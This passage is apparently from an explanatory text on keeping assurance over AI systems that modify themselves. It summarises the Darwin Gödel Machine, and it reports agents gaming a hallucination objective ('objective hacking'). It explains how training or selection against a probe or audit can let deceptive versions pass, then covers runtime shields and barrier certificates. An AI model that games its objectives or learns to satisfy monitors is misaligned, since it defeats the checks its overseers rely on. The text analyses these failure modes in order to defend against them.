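In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of an AI that rewrites its own code but replaced the proof with tests. They started with one simple coding agent, a program that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read, write and run code. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from an archive studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Agents were more likely to be chosen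 to produce the next version if they scored higher on the tests or had produced fewer new agents.

The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The model's weights never changed, so the gains came from changes to the surrounding code, such as better editing tools and a routine that made several attempts and picked the best. The best SWE-bench agent also outperformed the original when run with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the improved one solved 59.5%.

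Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parent versions. A Gödel machine could have accepted them only with a proof that they would lead to better ones. Testing found improvements that nobody could have proved in advance, which supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to drop the proof requirement.

But the tests measured coding ability, not whether later versions kept any safety property. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify whatever the benchmark leaves out. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and human monitoring, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. The agents couldn't change the procedure that selected parents and maintained the archive, so part of the system was still a fixed external check, though one based on tests. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that later systems, including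 Hyperagents, also let the AI edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

The model stayed the same, so an existing probe would still have worked on it, though the prompts would have been unfamiliar. If future systems also train their own successors, as Zhang and colleagues propose, the probe would need retesting on each successor, and a new base model would probably need a new probe.

### When the system adapts to the check

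Zhang and colleagues also had their system try to reduce hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. They report "objective hacking", in which an agent got a high score without solving the problem.

Any system optimised against a monitor can learn to pass the monitor's checks instead of doing what its designers wanted. This can happen with a linear probe because its score doesn't change when the model's activations move at right angles to the probe's direction. Training that rewards a low score may remove the bad behaviour or only the sign of it that the probe measures, and the probe gives the same reading either way. Tsatsos didn't study training that rewarded a model for a low probe score, so his results don't show that probes would stay reliable under it.

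Selection can have the same effect without any training on the monitor. Suppose a developer discards every version that fails an audit, and a deceptive version has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer tries 20 deceptive versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An auditor can reduce the problem by keeping some monitors out of both training and selection and using them only for a final check.

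A sound verifier can't be fooled in this way, but a system can exploit what the specification leaves out. The reservoir's specification doesn't limit how much water goes downstream, so a system could open the drain while the river is already in flood. This might flood the village even though every proof would be valid.

### Runtime shields and barrier certificates

A runtime shield is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that could break a safety rule. The reservoir's verifier and backup rule together form one. The guarantee holds however the learner changes, because it concerns only the actions that get through.

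Engineers often design a shield around a function h of the system's state that is at least zero when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. If the state is x, the action is u and the disturbance is w, let F(x, u, w) be the next state according to the world model. For every safe x, there has to be an action u such that, for every disturbance w that the model allows,

$$h\big(F(x,u,w)\big) \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x), \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1.$$

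The shield permits only actions that satisfy this inequality. If h starts at or above zero, it stays at or above zero, so "h ≥ 0" is an inductive invariant. A function used to prove safety this way is called a barrier certificate, or a control barrier function when a controller chooses the actions.

For the reservoir, which overflows at 100 units, h is 100 minus the water level. The model allows up to 5 units of rain an hour. If γ = 1, the shield lets the drain stay closed whenever the level is at most 95. If γ = 0.25, h may shrink by at most a quarter each hour, so the drain can stay closed through a possible rise of 5 only when h is at least 20, or the level is at most 80. Above 80, the drain has to open, which always satisfies the inequality because it lowers the water.

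A smaller γ leaves more room for errors in the model. A learner rewarded for storing water will keep the level as high as the shield allows. If 10 units of rain then fall in an hour, twice the assumed maximum, a closed reservoir rises from 95 to 105 with γ = 1, but only from 80 to 90 with γ = 0.25. However, the reservoir holds less water in every ordinary week under the stricter shield.

The guarantee also assumes that the gauge is accurate, that the drain opens on command, and that the shield responds in time. The learner must be unable to alter or bypass the shield. Engineers can support these assumptions for the reservoir with tests and a second gauge. A chatbot has no comparable shield, because nobody has a function h that measures how close a conversation is to causing harm.

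| Change after the check | Effect on a proof | Effect on interpretability evidence | What can keep or restore assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New context or memory | holds if it covers every input the system can now receive | tools still run, but their old error rates may not apply | prove that stored outputs stay within the covered inputs; retest the tools |
| New training | lapses when the possible change exceeds the margin | probes often carry over; autoencoders do so less reliably | keep the weights in a certified region or verify again; retest on labelled examples |
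| Self-modification and successors | covers every version if each permitted update preserves an invariant | a new base model probably needs new tools | a fixed external checker that the system can't alter |
| Pressure from the check | stays valid if sound, but the system may exploit gaps in the specification | the system may learn to satisfy the monitor | a shield on actions; monitors kept out of training and selection |
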